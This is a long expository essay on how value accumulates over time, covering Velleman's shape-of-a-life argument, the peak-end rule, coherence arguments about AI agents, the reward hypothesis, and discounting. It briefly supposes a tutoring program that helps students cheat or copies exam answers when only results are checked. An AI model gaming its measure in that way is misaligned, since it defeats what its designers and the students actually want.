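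His treatment of animals is harder to accept. He assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as lasting through time, and concludes that no sequence of moments can be better for it than another. This implies that a year of pain is no worse for a cow than a day, although each painful moment is bad for it at the time.

### Attempts to restore the sum

Defenders of summing can try to count the value of the story as part of the value of its moments. John Broome made a similar argument about fairness in *Weighing Goods* (1991). An equal distribution can seem better than an unequal one with the same total, which suggests that the overall good is more than the sum of what is good for each person. Broome answered that unfairness is itself a harm to the person who receives too little. Once that harm is counted, the overall good can still equal the sum. By the same reasoning, the politician's election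 day would be better for him than the day of the lottery win, because a reward for past effort is good for him when he receives it.

Velleman would reply that a person's well-being at a moment depends only on facts about that moment. We don't tell someone whose hopes came true at fifty that their wretched childhood was fine after all. This is a good objection to revising the value of the past, but a weaker one to assigning extra value to the later moment, because by then the effort has already happened and the person usually knows about it.

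Letting the score for each stage depend on everything before it removes the saving in numbers. The first stage then needs 10 numbers, the second 100 and the third 1,000. The total is 1,110, more than the 1,000 needed to score the histories directly.

Hersch and Weltman (2022) defend what they call well-being atomism, the claim that the value of a life depends solely on the value of each of its moments. Richard Kraut, in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, would judge a life by adding up the good and subtracting the bad, giving every period equal weight. He thinks the story of a life matters only when it affects the person's experience. This view handles many of Velleman's cases, since people usually know whether their efforts paid off and feel differently as a result. Kraut and Velleman disagree about a teacher who dies wrongly believing that her students learned nothing. Kraut thinks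 her unnoticed success does not make her life any better for her.

People who prefer the improving life may disagree about why it is better. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, finds it plausible that an upward slope makes a life better, but asks why it would. If late success is good because it completes something the person had long worked for, then the slope is only a sign of what matters. A designer who rewarded upward slopes for their own sake could produce them by making the early years worse.

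### How people remember episodes

The preference for an improving life might also come from a habit of judging episodes by how they end. According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense and final moments, and give little weight to how long it lasted. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes one of the first experiments. Volunteers held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. On another occasion they did the same, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still painful for most of them but less so. When they could choose which to repeat, most chose the longer version.

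Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman tested the idea in a randomised trial published in 2003. The 682 patients were having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible instrument. Half had the ordinary procedure. For the other half, the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument in the rectum at the end, which was uncomfortable but usually less painful than what had come before. On a ten-point scale, patients in the extended group rated the pain of the final moments at 1.7 on average, compared with 2.5 in the ordinary group. They also rated the whole experience as less unpleasant, at 4.4 compared with 4.9, although the extension had only added discomfort. In the following years, patients in the extended group were somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy.

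These ratings show how people judge an episode afterwards, not which procedure was better for the patients. Two people can agree on every figure in the trial and still disagree about which was better. One who thinks pain is bad when it happens can say that the extended group was slightly worse off and misremembered the experience, while one who thinks memories matter in themselves can say that the group was better off. There is also an instrumental argument for the longer procedure, since doctors may find a cancer early in a patient who is willing to return.

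The trial doesn't refute Velleman either, because a gradual reduction in discomfort doesn't reward or redeem anything. But it gives some reason to distrust the first comparison of the two lives, in which readers know little except that one gets better and the other gets worse. The politician and the lottery win are better evidence for his view, because the two endings could be equally happy.

Other research suggests that endings do not always have this effect. In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, researchers added two minutes of easier exercise to the end of an exercise test for 47 people. Peak breathlessness accounted for 43% of the variation in how breathless people remembered being, and the final level added nothing. *Mental effort and discomfort* found that people's memories of a demanding mental task reflected the peak, the end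 and the average, but not the total. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a study of whole days in three national samples, in which people largely ignored how the day ended, and the best predictor of how they rated it was their average feeling, weighted by duration. A life is much longer than any of these episodes, so it isn't clear which result should apply to it.

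The tutoring system could also get good ratings without good outcomes. *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* applies the rule to a vocabulary app. If students tend to remember the end of a lesson, a system that tried to maximise their ratings might finish every evening with easy exercises, whether or not they learned more.

### The charge of emptiness

A utility function over histories can represent Velleman's view, Kraut's view or the preferences of someone who cares only about memories. Critics object that because such a function can represent anything, it can't be used to predict how an agent will behave.

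The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that any behaviour can be described as maximising a utility function over whole histories. If the tutoring system drills past papers on Mondays, shows a blank screen on Tuesdays and repeats the first lesson every Wednesday, the observer can give a utility of 1 to the exact history that results and 0 to every other history. The system has then achieved the highest possible utility. If chance affects the results, the observer can instead give 1 to every history in which each action follows the system's actual rule, and 0 to every other history. The system is then certain to get 1, and no other rule can do better. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that any history of behaviour is consistent with the agent being coherent.

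Shah was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that a sufficiently optimised agent would appear coherent to humans. Yudkowsky reasoned that incoherent preferences lead to needless losses, which any strong process of improvement should remove. Ngo illustrates the dispute with a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller's preferences are about which city to be in, those preferences are circular, and the traveller has spent $150 to end up back at the start. But the traveller may simply like travelling in a circle, if the preferences are about histories.

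Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still has content despite this argument, because its conditions apply to preferences between all possible lotteries, including ones the agent will never face. An agent who prefers history A to history B, B to C, and C to A violates transitivity, however much detail the histories contain. But only one history ever happens, so nobody can observe the agent making all three choices. Knowing the agent's complete rule for choosing actions wouldn't reveal the violation either, because Shah's construction works for any rule. An observer would need to know how the agent ranked lotteries that were not available to it.

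One might dismiss Shah's utility function as a trick, because writing it down requires writing down the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Requiring utility functions to be much simpler than the behaviour would exclude Shah's function in most cases, but simplicity isn't enough by itself. The simplest function gives 0 to every history, so every possible behaviour maximises it.

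### Requiring indifference

Philosophers were discussing the same problem well before Shah. In *Weighing Goods*, Broome describes a man called Maurice who chooses Rome over mountaineering, staying at home over Rome, and mountaineering over staying at home. Maurice explains this circle by saying that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when the alternative is Rome. If "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering" are different outcomes, his ranking is consistent. From best to worst, it is: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering.

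That seems a fair description of Maurice. But if people may always split an outcome in two, nobody can ever violate transitivity. Filipović credits Broome with this warning in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Broome's solution was to allow a split only when the difference between the two outcomes makes it rational to prefer one to the other. When it doesn't, rationality requires indifference between them.

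With this restriction, the theory can rule out some preferences. Maurice may distinguish the two ways of staying at home if cowardice is a reason to care about the difference. The traveller has made a mistake unless something about the journey justifies preferring it to staying put. The restriction also excludes Shah's function, because that function counts a system as a complete failure if it pauses for one second longer on a Tuesday. It allows Velleman's distinctions if it is rational to care whether effort led to success.

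If rationality requires indifference between some outcomes, someone must decide which differences are worth caring about. A person with a harmless but peculiar attachment to one second over another would count as irrational. Expected utility theory would also no longer be neutral about what people should want. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, raises this problem for followers of David Hume who hold that reason requires consistent preferences but doesn't otherwise restrict them. He argues that the demand for consistency is empty without requirements of indifference.

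*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends the moderate Humean. It argues that decision theory assumes a description of the problem that already includes everything relevant to the agent, and doesn't determine whether that description is legitimate. We can therefore ask Maurice whether he saw two ways of staying at home. If he didn't, his preferences are inconsistent by his own standards. This reply works well for people who can report honestly what matters to them, but it doesn't help an observer who has only a record of their behaviour.

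### Limiting preferences to states or resources

Another way to make the theory rule out some behaviour is to let utility depend only on the state of the world, not on how the world got there. In Ngo's version, each state has a fixed value, like the reward in a Markov decision process, and a coherent agent always takes the action with the highest expected total value. The traveller no longer counts as coherent, because someone whose preferences were about cities would do better to stay in the one they valued most than to keep paying to leave it.

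However, this restriction also excludes the writer who wants a reader every year. In an example Ngo got from Shah, a musician wants to play a great song in full, and would not be satisfied to play only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. The restriction excludes this preference too. People who want to keep their promises, or to earn their success, also care about how things came about. Ngo thinks almost everyone has some preferences of this kind.

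A designer can bring some of these aims back by adding a record of the past to the state. For the writer, the state need only record whether every year so far has had a reader. But this starts to weaken the restriction. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is older and remembers the journey, so the final state is not the one they left. Ngo points out that no choice repeats exactly. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later, we normally call that inconsistent, even though accepting it the second time leaves them with both an ice cream and a memory of refusing one. The theorems don't require an agent to ignore that memory. To rule out the circular journey and keep the song, the designer has to decide which parts of the past belong in the state, and Broome's solution requires the same kind of judgement.

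Ngo concluded that researchers should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead talk about "goal-directedness", a notion he admits is subjective. He later added a note that he was no longer confident in his two definitions of coherence, though he stood by the broad argument.

The last reply concerns waste. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay that disputes such claims, cites a version in which any system either behaves like an expected utility maximiser or throws away resources. A system throws away resources, in this sense, if it ends up with less of one thing than it could have had, without gaining any of another. An observer can measure this, because the traveller is back in the same city with $150 less. The observer also doesn't have to judge which preferences are rational, as long as everyone agrees on a list of resources that the agent wants.

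But spending resources on something one enjoys can look the same as wasting them. A tourist who pays $150 for a day trip through the same three cities buys the same tickets as the confused traveller. An observer has to know whether the trip was worth anything to the person who took it to tell them apart. And an agent that doesn't want money loses nothing it cares about by giving it away.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues more modestly that agents with inconsistent preferences have an incentive to become more consistent, and that competition favours those that do. This can make some behaviour less likely without ruling any out. A tutoring company that wants its students to pass in June would soon replace a program that showed blank screens on Tuesdays. But the prediction depends on what the company checks. A program that helped students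 cheat might survive if the company looked only at exam results. If the company also checked how students passed, it would be selecting programs by their histories.

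## Adding up value over successive periods

Scoring each stage separately and adding the scores takes far fewer numbers than scoring every history, but the sum ranks the histories correctly only if the designer's preferences have a particular structure. Economists worked out most of that structure around 1960, and AI researchers have since adapted their work to agents that learn from rewards.

### Separability

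Suppose a history has three parts, (a, b, c), for what happens at school, in training and at work. Write ≽ for "is at least as good as". Preferences are strongly separable if the ranking of what happens in some of the periods never depends on what happens in the rest. For school and training, this means that

(a, b, c) ≽ (a′, b′, c) exactly when (a, b, c′) ≽ (a′, b′, c′)

and the same must hold for every other group of periods. *Separability*, a textbook chapter on how values combine, contrasts this with a weaker condition that considers one item at a time. Someone renting a flat may always prefer to pay less, whatever the size and location. But they may also prefer a large central flat to a small one by the beach when both cost £500, and have the opposite preference when both cost £400. Their preferences are weakly separable but not strongly separable, so no sum of scores for size, location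 and price can represent them.

The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that strong separability is what a sum requires. If preferences are complete and transitive, and at least three items matter, a sum of separate scores represents them exactly when they are strongly separable. (There is a further technical condition if the possibilities are too numerous to list.)

Debreu's theorem concerns certain outcomes, and adding up value over lotteries requires further assumptions. Suppose school and work can each go well, which scores 1, or badly, which scores 0. One programme offers an even chance that both go well or both go badly. Another guarantees that exactly one goes well, with an even chance of which. The expected sum is 1 for both programmes, so an agent who maximises it is indifferent between them. Someone who wants above all to avoid failing at both would choose the second, even if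 they ranked the four certain histories just as the sum does. Epstein (1983) points out in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty* that additive utility implies indifference to this kind of correlation between periods.

### Stationarity and the discount factor

Separability still allows a different scoring rule for each period. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied programmes of consumption that go on forever, and added a condition that makes one rule do for all of them. Write (a, x) for a programme that starts with a and continues with x. Preferences are stationary if

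(a, x) ≽ (a, y) exactly when x ≽ y

Stationarity means that putting the same first period in front of two programmes, and so delaying both, doesn't change which is better. A person who prefers £100 today to £105 tomorrow, but £105 in eleven days to £100 in ten, violates stationarity.

Stationarity also means one can assume less separability. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) explain in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* that it is enough to assume trade-offs between the first two periods don't depend on later ones, because stationarity extends this condition to the remaining periods.

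The two conditions lead to the discounted sum as follows. By separability, the utility of a programme is a score for the first period plus a total for everything after it:

U(a, x) = v(a) + W(x)

By stationarity, W must rank the continuations in the same order as U would if they began today. W and U are both sums over periods, and if the range of possibilities is rich enough, two such sums can agree on every ranking only if they differ just in their unit and their zero. So there is a positive number γ and a constant k such that

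W(x) = γ × U(x) + k

Adding k to the score for the first period, and calling the result r(a), gives

U(a, x) = r(a) + γ × U(x)

Value functions in a Markov decision process obey this recursion. Applying it again to x, and then to what follows x, gives r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. For example, with γ = 0.9 and rewards of 2, 0 and 10, the last period is worth 10, the last two are worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the whole history is worth 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1.

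These steps don't require γ to be below 1, but without discounting, an endless stream of good periods would add up to infinity. Koopmans showed that simple postulates imply impatience for at least some broad classes of endless programmes. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* traces this result to his requirement that changing only the first period can make a difference. Without discounting, a planner could justify starving the first generation for a tiny improvement that lasted forever. This is a reason to discount an infinite future, but it doesn't justify counting a student's thirties for less than their twenties.

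Koopmans's proof had technical faults. He never specified which programmes his conditions covered, and the conditions implied that utility has an upper and a lower limit. Bleichrodt and colleagues removed these limits by requiring, among other things, that the very remote future have little effect on preferences.

Someone who rejects stationarity can still use a weighted sum. In *Discounting Models for Outcomes over Continuous Time*, Harvey and Østerdal (2011) assume a form of separability without stationarity and derive weights that never rise over time but needn't fall exponentially. An analyst can then give the distant future more weight than a constant discount factor would.

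Neither condition is convincing as a general requirement of rationality. *Separability* gives the example of a person who likes a glass of wine now and then but not every day. Whether they want wine on Friday depends on whether they had some on Thursday, which violates both conditions. *Separability* suggests that a list of daily drinks leaves out one of the person's basic desires, which is to drink wine only occasionally. That seems right, but whether this desire is met depends on the pattern across days, so a sum of each day's value can't include it. Velleman's politician, whose late success matters because of his earlier efforts, presents the same difficulty.

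### Practising on exactly one of two days

Adding up value over successive periods can fail with as few as two days. Suppose a music student should practise on exactly one of the two days, because the student would learn nothing without practising and would strain a wrist by practising two days in a row.

| First day | Second day | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Practise | Practise | 0 |
| Practise | Rest | 1 |
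| Rest | Practise | 1 |
| Rest | Rest | 0 |

Let p₁ and p₂ be the scores for practising on the first and second day, and q₁ and q₂ the scores for resting. The two bad histories require p₁ + p₂ = 0 and q₁ + q₂ = 0, so all four scores must add up to 0. But the two good histories require p₁ + q₂ = 1 and q₁ + p₂ = 1, so the same scores must also add up to 2, which is impossible. Discounting doesn't help, because it only rescales the second day's scores, which could already take any value.

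As with the writer who wants a reader every year, the designer can fix this by adding a record to the state, here whether the student practised on the first day. Practising after a rest or resting after practice then earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The rewards now add up correctly in all four histories.

Some aims require little extra memory. To have the student practise on exactly three days in a month, the designer needs only a running count with five values (none, one, two, three, and more than three). But if the value of a month depended on the full pattern of practice over 30 days, the state might have to distinguish more than a billion records by the end, and an agent that learns by trial and error would encounter hardly any of them twice. Adding memory also changes what the scores mean, because the score for practising on the second day now depends on what the student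 did on the first.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that an agent receives over time. He called this the reward hypothesis. If he was right, rewards are enough to state any task anyone might want a machine to do. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions under which the hypothesis is true, rather than accepting or rejecting it.

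They first point out that it holds trivially if the reward may depend on the entire past. Any agent that meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions has a utility function over histories, and the reward for each step can be the resulting change in utility. In the practice example, the first day of practice would earn 1 and a second day would earn −1. Calculating such a reward may require a perfect memory, so the interesting question is when a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, is enough.

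Bowling and colleagues take a goal to be a set of preferences over lotteries, in which the outcomes are finite histories of observations and actions. Four of their conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. The fifth is new, and they call it temporal γ-indifference. Take any two histories A and B, and any step t that could come before them. The condition requires that putting t in front multiply the difference in utility between A and B by a factor that depends only on t:

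u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. The condition is supposed to concern preferences, so Bowling and colleagues state it without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. One gives (t, A) with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise. The other gives (t, B) with the same probability and A otherwise. If γ(t) is 1, the chances are even, and the agent doesn't care which of the two histories comes after t, even if A is far better than B.

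The proof takes one line. Let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, set its utility to 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone. The equation then becomes

u(t, A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

which is Koopmans's recursion, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step. They also prove the converse, that any preferences with this form meet all five conditions. A step with γ(t) = 0 ends the task, since nothing after it counts, so one formula covers tasks that finish and tasks that don't.

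A designer could also use this result to find the numbers. If one lesson has a utility of 2 and two identical lessons in a row have a utility of 3.8, then 3.8 = 2 + γ × 2, and γ is 0.9. Bowling and colleagues give a procedure that uses comparisons like this, so the work grows with the number of possible steps, not the number of histories.

The practice example fails the fifth condition. Multiplying a difference by a number between 0 and 1 can shrink or remove it but can't reverse it. So under this condition, if practising is better than resting after one kind of first day, it has to be at least as good as resting after the other.

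The theorem covers an agent with goals of its own, which calculates its reward from what it has just observed and done. It also covers a designer who holds the preferences and sends the agent its reward. In the second case, the histories consist of the designer's observations, which may include things the agent never sees. A tutoring system that saw only lesson records couldn't calculate a reward for competence at work, but a designer who followed the students' careers could supply one. The designer could also keep a note of the first day's practice to reward the second day correctly. The agent would still need that note to choose well on the second day, because the reward comes after it has chosen.

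People's goals may not meet the five conditions. Psychologists have found many ways in which human choices violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from how one behaves in pursuing it. This is a fair defence for people who could state their goals consistently if they thought about them, but it doesn't establish how many could.

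### Steps that change the weight of the future

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had earlier added a simpler condition to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They call it memorylessness: when an agent compares two futures from the same state, the way it reached that state makes no difference. From this they derive

u(t, A) = r(t) + m(t) × u(A)

where m(t) is any positive number. They call this an affine reward. It needs two numbers per step instead of one per history, and it guarantees that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, provided the policies have well-defined values. Unlike γ(t), the multiplier m(t) may be greater than 1, as when a first course makes everything a student does later more valuable. Bowling and colleagues show that their own fifth condition is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may also exceed 1.

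An ordinary sum, with every multiplier equal to 1, needs a stronger condition, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. In an ordinary sum, choosing the better option in each period always gives the better total, but this can fail when the multiplier depends on the earlier choice. Suppose cramming is worth 2 but multiplies the value of everything later by 0.1, while steady study is worth 1 and leaves later value unchanged. An interesting job is worth 10 and a dull one 5. Cramming by itself is better than steady study, and the interesting job is better than the dull one after either. But cramming followed by the interesting job is worth 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, while steady study followed by the dull job is worth 1 + 5 = 6.

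Economists had a version of the affine form decades earlier. Epstein assumed that preferences about future consumption don't depend on past consumption, and derived a utility function in which the discount factor depends on how much a person consumes today. He got a constant discount factor only by also assuming that preferences about the first two periods don't depend on what comes later.

An affine reward could express the practice example if multipliers could be negative. Give practice a reward of 1 and a multiplier of −1, and rest a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. Practising twice is then worth 1 − 1 = 0, and the other three histories also come out right. But with a negative multiplier, practising today reverses the agent's preferences about tomorrow, so the agent would have to remember what it did today in order to act on them. Memorylessness excludes negative multipliers for this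 reason.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied whether a reward can convey the task a person wants an agent to do. The person might specify the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. For all three, they found tasks in particular environments that no Markov reward can express. They also gave efficient procedures that determine whether a suitable reward exists and construct it if it does.

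Some of their counterexamples have the same structure as the practice example. There are two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take different actions in the two states. Whether an action is right in one state depends on what the agent does in the other, so scoring the two choices separately cannot work.

Other preferences between policies involve states that the agent never reaches. Suppose a tutoring system could open a file of exam answers but never does. The designer accepts a policy that would close the file at once if it were open, and rejects one that would copy the answers. Both policies produce the same histories, so they earn the same rewards. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that preferences between policies depend only on the histories the policies produce. That is reasonable if the environment is fixed. But a designer who isn't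 certain the file will stay closed has good reason to care what each policy would do if it opened, and should include some histories in which it does.

A single policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions from the current state, is always easy to express with rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that the designer can give +1 for each action that follows the rule and −1 for each that doesn't. But the designer has to know the right behaviour in advance, and the agent is usually built to find it.

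Memory can't repair every failure. It doesn't help, for example, when the aim is to maximise one total while keeping the expected value of another within a limit. Suppose students may study for at most two hours an evening on average. Plan A takes two hours and is worth 4. Plan B takes three hours and is worth 6, but it breaks the limit, so A is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides between each of these plans and plan C, which takes one hour and is worth 1. A with C averages 1.5 hours and is worth 2.5, while B with C averages two hours and is worth 3.5. Both are within the limit, so B with C is better. This reversal violates independence, which every expected sum of rewards satisfies. It also means that a student whose coin toss selects B studies for three hours every evening, although the designer would have rejected B on its own. That is strange if the limit is meant to protect each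 student from exhaustion, but sensible if it reflects a fixed supply of tutors.

Aversion to risk causes similar trouble. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive a further 0 or 1. It aims for a high average total with low variance, so suppose its score is the average minus three times the variance. If it always takes 1, its total is 1 or 2 with equal chances, and its score is 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If it takes the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1 and its score is 1. This better policy requires the agent to remember the random result, and Bowling and colleagues say that adding the result to the state overcomes the problem.

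But that only allows a reward to produce the right choice. No reward function can represent the agent's whole ranking, however much information the state includes. A certain total of 2 scores more than a certain total of 1, so independence requires an even chance of 1 or 2 to be better than a certain 1, but that gamble scores only 0.75.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies three classes of task rather than isolated counterexamples: multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express the resulting ranking of policies. A Markov reward can fail to express a multi-objective task even without a limit or an aversion to risk, for instance when each objective has its own discount factor.

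### Goods without a common scale

Completeness, one of the five conditions, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or values them equally. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that this excludes some familiar values. Happiness and justice may be incomparable, so that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. A walk on the beach and a breakfast may be incommensurable, with no common unit for measuring both. The paper cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

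A common test in philosophy suggests that people who can't compare two things are not merely indifferent between them. Suppose a parent can't decide between a happier childhood for their daughter and a better career. If they were indifferent, adding one day of holiday to the childhood would make them choose it, but most parents would still be undecided.

A designer might also point out that whatever the tutoring system does each evening will favour either childhood or career. But choosing one doesn't require believing that it is better, let alone putting a number on how much better. The reward function supplies such a number anyway, and the system will apply it to every later choice between the two, including ones the parent would have wanted to think about.

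Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask designers to recognise that writing down a Markov reward commits them to a goal that meets all five conditions, and to consider other ways of describing goals, though they don't conclude that researchers should give up rewards. One option is to drop completeness, as the mathematician Robert Aumann did in 1962. He showed that, under suitable conditions, an agent with gaps in its preferences still has a utility function that agrees with all the preferences it does have. But the function also ranks the pairs on which the agent has no preference, and different functions that fit equally well can rank those pairs in opposite ways.

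## Combining objectives that have different horizons

Even if a designer can measure every aim on one scale, the aims may have different horizons. The pleasure of an easy lesson loses most of its value if it doesn't come tonight, while an hour of hard study is worth nearly as much if the student does it tomorrow. A Markov reward with its own discount factor can represent each aim separately, but an agent that adds the two may never carry out the plan it thinks best.

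### Procrastination

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the discounted totals for play and work.

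| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.9² × 3.00 = 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow onwards. But tomorrow the agent will face the same four plans with the same values, so it will put off work again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

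From today's point of view, playing tomorrow is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent plans to work. The next day, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so the agent now prefers to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses many cases like this, in which a person's series of decisions badly serves concerns they have had all along.

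The economist Robert Strotz analysed such reversals in a 1955–56 paper. He distinguished people who foresee that they will abandon their plans from people who don't. Those who foresee it can make a binding commitment or choose the best plan that they will actually follow. Foresight alone doesn't help Pitis's agent, because if it expects to play every day from tomorrow, playing today gives a total of 1.00, while working today gives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.80.

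### The impossibility theorem

Pitis shows that the trouble isn't peculiar to these numbers. He sets out four conditions for combining objectives:

- Each objective, and the combination, satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- Each objective, and the combination, is dynamically consistent, so today's preferences about tomorrow's choices still hold tomorrow.
- If every objective is indifferent between two options, so is the combination. Economists call this Pareto indifference.
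- The method works for any set of objectives that meet the conditions above, and every objective can affect the result. Pitis calls these technical conditions.

Pareto indifference is a weak requirement because it doesn't make the combination follow a preference that all the objectives share. Pitis doesn't require more because he wants to allow for deviant objectives. For example, if everyone but a sociopath is indifferent between two options, the group may prefer the option the sociopath likes less.

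He proves that no method meets all four conditions if discount factors can differ. The proof uses two earlier results. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and dynamic consistency together imply the recursion in which value equals reward plus discounted future value. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and Pareto indifference together imply that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant, with the same weights in every situation. The economist John Harsanyi published this second result in 1955.

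Now take two futures, X and Y, that could follow the same action today. Let D₁ and D₂ be the advantage of X over Y tomorrow according to each of two objectives, and let w₁ and w₂ be their weights. Today's combined advantage of X can be calculated by discounting each objective separately and then adding, or by adding first and then applying the combination's own discount factor, γ. The two results must be equal:

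w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ × (w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

If X and Y are equally good for the first objective but not for the second, D₁ is 0 and γ must equal γ₂. If they are equally good only for the second, γ must equal γ₁. Both kinds of pair exist when the objectives conflict, because an agent can adjust the odds in a lottery between a good and a bad future until the lottery is as good for one objective as some third future. So the two discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂, must be equal.

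In the procrastination example, let X be playing tomorrow and Y be working tomorrow. The advantage of X over Y is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 when evaluated tomorrow, but 0.25 − 0.27 = −0.02 when evaluated today. No positive discount factor can turn 0.2 into −0.02.

This also limits the reward hypothesis, even without unusual goals. The sum of work and play has no Markov reward, even though each has an ordinary one by itself.

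### A reward that depends on the past

In Pitis's solution, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after each step. Play and work both start with a weight of 1, and after a day the weights are 0.5 and 0.9. Play is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. These are the values the agent gave them the day before, so it still chooses work, as planned.

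The reward is no longer Markov in the original states, because a day of play brings less reward the later it comes. To fix this, the agent needs to add only one number to the state for each objective and update it at each step, rather than remember its whole history. If the discount factors are constant, these numbers depend only on how much time has passed, so in the example a count of days would be enough. If the factors vary with the state and action, the numbers also depend on what the agent has done.

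The designer still has to choose a discount factor for the combination. Pitis mentions using the highest of the individual factors, or scaling the weights so that they always add up to 1, but he regards the choice as a normative question and leaves it open.

The designer must also decide when to start the count. A tutoring system that restarted the count every morning and reset its weights to 1 would offer an easy evening every day. If the count never restarts, the preferences held on the first day determine every later decision. That may suit a student with a five-year plan, but Pitis objects that a generation shouldn't have to carry out the preferences of its ancestors.

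His compromise is "historical discounting". At each step, the new weight is η times the weight carried over from the past, plus (1 − η) times the weight the present decision-maker would choose afresh. With η = 1, the agent follows the first day's plan forever, while with η = 0 it forgets the past and procrastinates. If preferences don't change and the combined discount factor is 0.9, the agent plays once and then works forever when η is above 0.9, but never starts work when η is 0.6 or below.

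Pitis also tried a case in which preferences do change. Over the first ten steps, the agent gradually stops valuing ordinary play and comes to value only occasional play. These are some of the results, with each plan's value according to the first day's preferences:

| η | What the agent does | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
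| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

Historical discounting is not strictly dynamically consistent, because the agent eventually departs from the plan that looked best at the start. The loss is small here. With η = 0.9, the first day's decision-maker still gets 97% of the highest possible value, and later preferences eventually prevail. The loss would be larger if the first decision-maker cared a lot about the distant future. Pitis doesn't offer a rule for choosing η.

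### Groups with different discount rates

Economists reached a similar result about groups. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) describes two people, Constantine and Patience, who enjoy the same things equally but have daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. They choose the option with the larger sum of their utilities. Ten units of enjoyment today are worth 10 + 10 = 20 to the pair, and 15 units tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10 today. If both options come a day later, the values are 10 × 1.3 = 13 and 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15.

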